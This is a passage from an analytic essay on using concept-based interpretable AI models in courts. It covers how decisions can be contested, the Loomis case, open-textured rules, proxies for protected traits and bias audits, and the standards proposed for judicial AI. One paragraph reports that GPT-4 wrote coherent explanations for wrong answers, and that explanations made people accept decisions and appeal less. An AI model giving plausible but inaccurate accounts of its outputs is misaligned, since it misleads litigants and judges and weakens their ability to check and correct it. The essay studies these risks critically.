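People who want to challenge a decision need a specific claim to dispute. If a post-hoc method highlights "adjourned" and "2019" in a case file, a lawyer can't tell what the software inferred from those words. A concept such as "delay by the applicant" is a claim the lawyer can deny with evidence, in terms the judge already uses. The lawyer can also dispute one concept without reopening the others.

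The structure also matches the distinction courts draw between fact and law. A litigant who challenges a score is usually disputing the facts, while one who challenges a weight or points to a missing concept is disputing the law. Valvoda and colleagues explain that appeal courts typically reconsider the legal arguments but accept the trial court's findings of fact. A litigant may therefore have only one good opportunity to correct a score, which is a reason for courts to disclose the scores before they rule.

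Porębski (2024), in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, says that a statement of reasons informs the parties and, more importantly, allows other courts to assess the decision. If a judge relied on a recommendation, an appeal court could see which findings had supported it from the recorded scores, but not from a bare probability.

Concepts also partly address a common doubt about rights to explanation, which critics call the transparency fallacy. Few litigants or lawyers can audit software, so a technical explanation may be useless to them. But they can argue about a concept, such as who asked for an adjournment, without understanding neural networks.

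But the doubt remains for challenges that concern the software as a whole. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, describe research on public defenders who had performance figures for forensic software but struggled to build a case against it, partly because they did not understand how such software is developed. A defender who suspected that a concept predictor was unreliable would have the same difficulty. Mansi and colleagues also cite evidence that judges do not find counterfactual explanations intuitive. The ministry's sentence might therefore be more useful to the worker than to a judge reviewing the decision.

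### Prediction and justification

The weight of −2.0 for "delay by the applicant" summarises how applicants with that feature fared in past cases. A lawyer can use it to estimate a client's chances, but the fact that similar applicants lost does not give a judge a reason to rule against this one. If earlier courts excused the authorities too readily, a model trained on their decisions will reproduce that mistake in its weights.

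The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão de Oliveira takes this objection furthest. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court's authority over the parties depends on a human judge having written reasons that fit the case and being able to defend them. In his view, statistical systems cannot supply such reasons, however accurate they are on average, because they produce correlations. He would allow software to support a decision as long as the judge's own reasoning remains the legal act.

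One of his examples, *State v. Loomis*, shows how a court can apply that distinction. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing but required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Courts could apply the same rule to a concept model. The judge would treat its output as a prompt to re-examine certain findings and would have to justify the judgment without it.

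Developers can also avoid learned weights by writing the rules by hand, as Collenette and colleagues did. Each rule is then a statement about what the law requires, which a judge could adopt as part of the reasons for a decision and a party could argue is wrong. This works well where the law has clear conditions. It works less well where judges must balance considerations, such as when they decide how much faster a court should handle a case about someone's health, because no guide gives the answer.

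*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* also discusses the argument by Zerilli and others that the objection holds software to a double standard, because people never see what really moved a human judge either. Parties contest the reasons in the judgment, and on this view it should be enough for an AI system to come with reasons of the same kind, even if they only approximate its computation.

The comparison overlooks that a judge's written reasons are the legal basis of the ruling, whatever prompted them, while an explanation of a score has no such status. If an appeal court rejects the judge's reasons, it may overturn the ruling. But a litigant can refute an explanation that misdescribes the computation without changing the score. Explanations of software therefore need to be faithful to the process that produced the result in a way that a judge's reasons do not. A simple label predictor offers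 that faithfulness, at least for the step from concepts to recommendation.

### Open-textured rules and new precedents

Legal rules use general words, and nobody can settle in advance how they apply to every case. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers bicycles or roller skates.

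"Inactive authorities" is open-textured too. If an epidemic closes the courts for six months, a judge has to decide whether the authorities were inactive in the legal sense. A concept predictor trained on earlier cases would still produce a score, but those cases would contain no answer for it to learn. Valvoda and colleagues emphasise that judges also make law. In common law countries such as England, a decision creates a rule for later cases with similar facts. They note that earlier systems built on hand-coded factors were hard to deploy because the law could change with every decision and people had to update the rules.

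A black-box model trained on old cases would be just as out of date as an old list of concepts, and its users would have more trouble noticing. With a visible list, lawyers can see which concept a new ruling affects and rewrite its definition. The software could also let a judge add a consideration that the list omits, and withhold its recommendation when such a consideration would matter. These measures keep the tool from deciding a new kind of case with an old list, but they also make it least helpful in novel cases.

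Rewriting a definition is a legal decision, and whoever makes it needs the authority to do so. Valvoda and colleagues warn that automating legal work could centralise power and make the legal system more brittle. If one vendor defined "inactive" for every court in a country, judges would have fewer occasions to disagree about its meaning, and such disagreements are one way the law develops. Courts that use concept models should therefore control and publish the definitions.

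In *H. v. Belgium*, the Strasbourg court wanted fuller reasons because the term "exceptional circumstances" was vague. A score alone is therefore least adequate for the concepts that are hardest to define.

### Neutral names and protected traits

A concept with a neutral name can act as a proxy for a protected trait such as ethnicity or sex. Suppose the concept predictor counts adjournments to find an interpreter as delay by the applicant. Applicants who don't speak the national language might then average 0.5 on that concept, and other applicants 0.2. With the other scores as in the worked example, an applicant scoring 0.5 would have a 0.69 probability of a violation, and one scoring 0.2 would have a 0.80 probability. Under the ministry's threshold of 0.70, only the second would win, although language is not on the list of concepts.

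In this example the error is in the concept predictor, because needing an interpreter is not the applicant's fault. Developers could correct the definition and relabel the cases. The problem is harder when the scores are right but the concept itself affects groups unequally. If police stop one ethnic group more often, members of that group may have more recorded convictions for the same behaviour. Even an accurate score for "previous convictions" would then carry that inequality into a prediction of reoffending.

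Concept models do not prevent either problem, but they make both easier to investigate. An auditor can compare each concept's scores across groups, then check a sample against the files to see whether a difference comes from the predictor or from the underlying facts. A court or legislator can then decide whether using that concept as a criterion is justified. With a black-box model, an auditor can find that one group does worse but has no named criteria to examine.

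Such an audit needs data on traits like ethnicity, which EU law normally protects from this kind of use. The original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary. The 2026 amendments extend this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The exception is meant to apply before the postponed duties do, so that developers can prepare. It does not help when nobody has recorded the trait, and a group may be too small for a useful comparison.

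### When the dispute is about the concept

In many cases, both sides accept the legal test but disagree about whether the facts meet it. The worker and the state might agree that inactivity by the authorities counts in the worker's favour, yet dispute whether a two-year wait for an expert report was inactivity. A concept model shows how inactivity affects the outcome, which neither side disputes, but not how it determined whether the wait was inactivity.

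The parties could check supporting passages and the answers to narrower questions about dates, but neither would explain why the model scored a two-year wait at 0.8 rather than 0.3.

The safest solution is to let people decide the disputed concepts. The software could score the concepts that both parties accept, leave the others blank and show how the result depends on them. In the worked example, it would report one probability if the judge finds that the applicant caused delay and another if the judge finds otherwise. The judge would then know how much that finding affects the result, but would have to make it without a suggestion from the software. This saves less work than a fully automatic model. When the difficult part of a case is a single disputed concept, the software contributes mostly routine calculation.

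This objection also affects how the law should classify such systems. Porębski divides models into those that people can interpret directly, black boxes with post-hoc explanations, and black boxes with none. He counts a model as interpretable only if people can understand it in practice, which excludes a decision tree with 10,000 nodes. A concept bottleneck model with a neural concept predictor does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The model is clearly interpretable if a person supplies the concept scores, but if a network supplies them, calling the whole system interpretable would mislead a court about the part most likely to be in dispute.

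### Do explanations serve the purposes of legal reasons?

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue more generally against relying on explanations of AI, whatever their form. They identify four purposes that reasons serve in law: improving decisions, supporting due process, respecting human agency and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that explanations for the people affected by AI fail at the first three purposes and are well suited only to the last.

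On this account, having to give reasons improves decisions because people slow down and think more carefully when they must justify themselves. They also care about their reputation and about being overturned. Software has no such concerns, so generating an explanation after a prediction does not improve the prediction.

On due process, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that methods such as LIME only roughly indicate what a model did, and that most people would struggle to read the output. They also doubt that a machine's explanation can express respect for a person's autonomy, though they leave that question mostly open.

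They see the danger in the authority of explanations, which can make people accept a decision without giving them any means of checking it. In one experiment they cite, people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 could write coherent explanations for wrong answers. In the Dublin experiment, explanations made people who imagined losing a case less inclined to appeal, which fits this concern.

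The argument is strongest against systems that replace human decision-makers and rely on post-hoc explanations. Where a judge still decides, the duty to write reasons still disciplines the judge. Concepts also support due process better than LIME does, because an affected person can understand and dispute them. They may restore some of the discipline that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider lost, since developers who must publish a list of concepts and weights have to defend their choices to lawyers.

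However, concept models may be riskier than other methods with respect to authority. A sceptical judge may ignore a heat map of highlighted words because it looks technical, but a table headed with the Strasbourg court's own criteria looks like legal reasoning even if the scores behind it are unreliable. A judge could copy the table's structure into a judgment without having examined the file. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no alternative to explanations, but their argument supports a practical rule that courts should not present concept scores to litigants as reasons until tests have shown that the scores are accurate and that correcting them works.

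### When should courts insist on interpretable models?

If an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, a court has to decide whether its explanations justify the lower accuracy. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* shows that the answer depends on why fair procedure matters. On an economic view, courts should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure, so interpretable software is worthwhile only if the errors it helps people catch outweigh any additional errors it makes and the cost of building it.

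The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people with the law on their side have a right to win, whatever the cost to society. That view favours faithful explanations of individual cases, because litigants need them to find mistakes, but it counts against a model that makes more mistakes. Those who value participation for the sake of human dignity may accept an explanation that is only a plausible approximation. The paper leans towards the relational view that procedures should treat people as equals and give them a real chance to be heard.

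Porębski proposes different standards for different areas of law. In criminal cases, he argues, courts should use only inherently interpretable models, because the state can imprison people and must give the accused the benefit of the doubt. An approximate explanation would create new doubts about the software, which a defence lawyer could exploit. He would set a lower standard for civil courts, because they place more weight on efficiency and their mistakes usually cost money. He considers black boxes without any explanation unacceptable in every court. The division is sensible as a starting point, but some civil cases, such as child custody disputes, can matter more to a person than a minor criminal charge.

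In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely apart. None of the studies had authors from both professions, and none of the legal studies evaluated a Korean model. They argue that principles such as judicial independence and the duty to give reasons should shape the design from the start rather than be added later as safeguards.

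They also propose that developers build an interpretable baseline, a simpler model used for comparison, before deployment. The baseline would show how much accuracy a court would gain by choosing a more opaque model. Applying Rudin's suggested rule against black boxes that perform no better than an interpretable model requires this information. Without a baseline, nobody can check a vendor's claim that accuracy requires opacity.

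Choi and Oh want explanations whose features make sense to lawyers, but their examples, LIME and SHAP, are post-hoc methods. Under their proposal, a black box with approximate explanations might therefore qualify as an interpretable baseline. A short list of sentencing factors with a linear label predictor would be a better baseline, because its features would be legally meaningful and the court would see the weights the model used.

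Choi and Oh also recommend predicting guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence in separate stages of a criminal case. This suits concept models well because different facts are relevant at each stage. Previous convictions, for example, often affect a sentence but are usually poor evidence that someone committed the crime. If the software had a separate list of concepts for each stage, a defence lawyer could see whether it had used a client's record to predict guilt.
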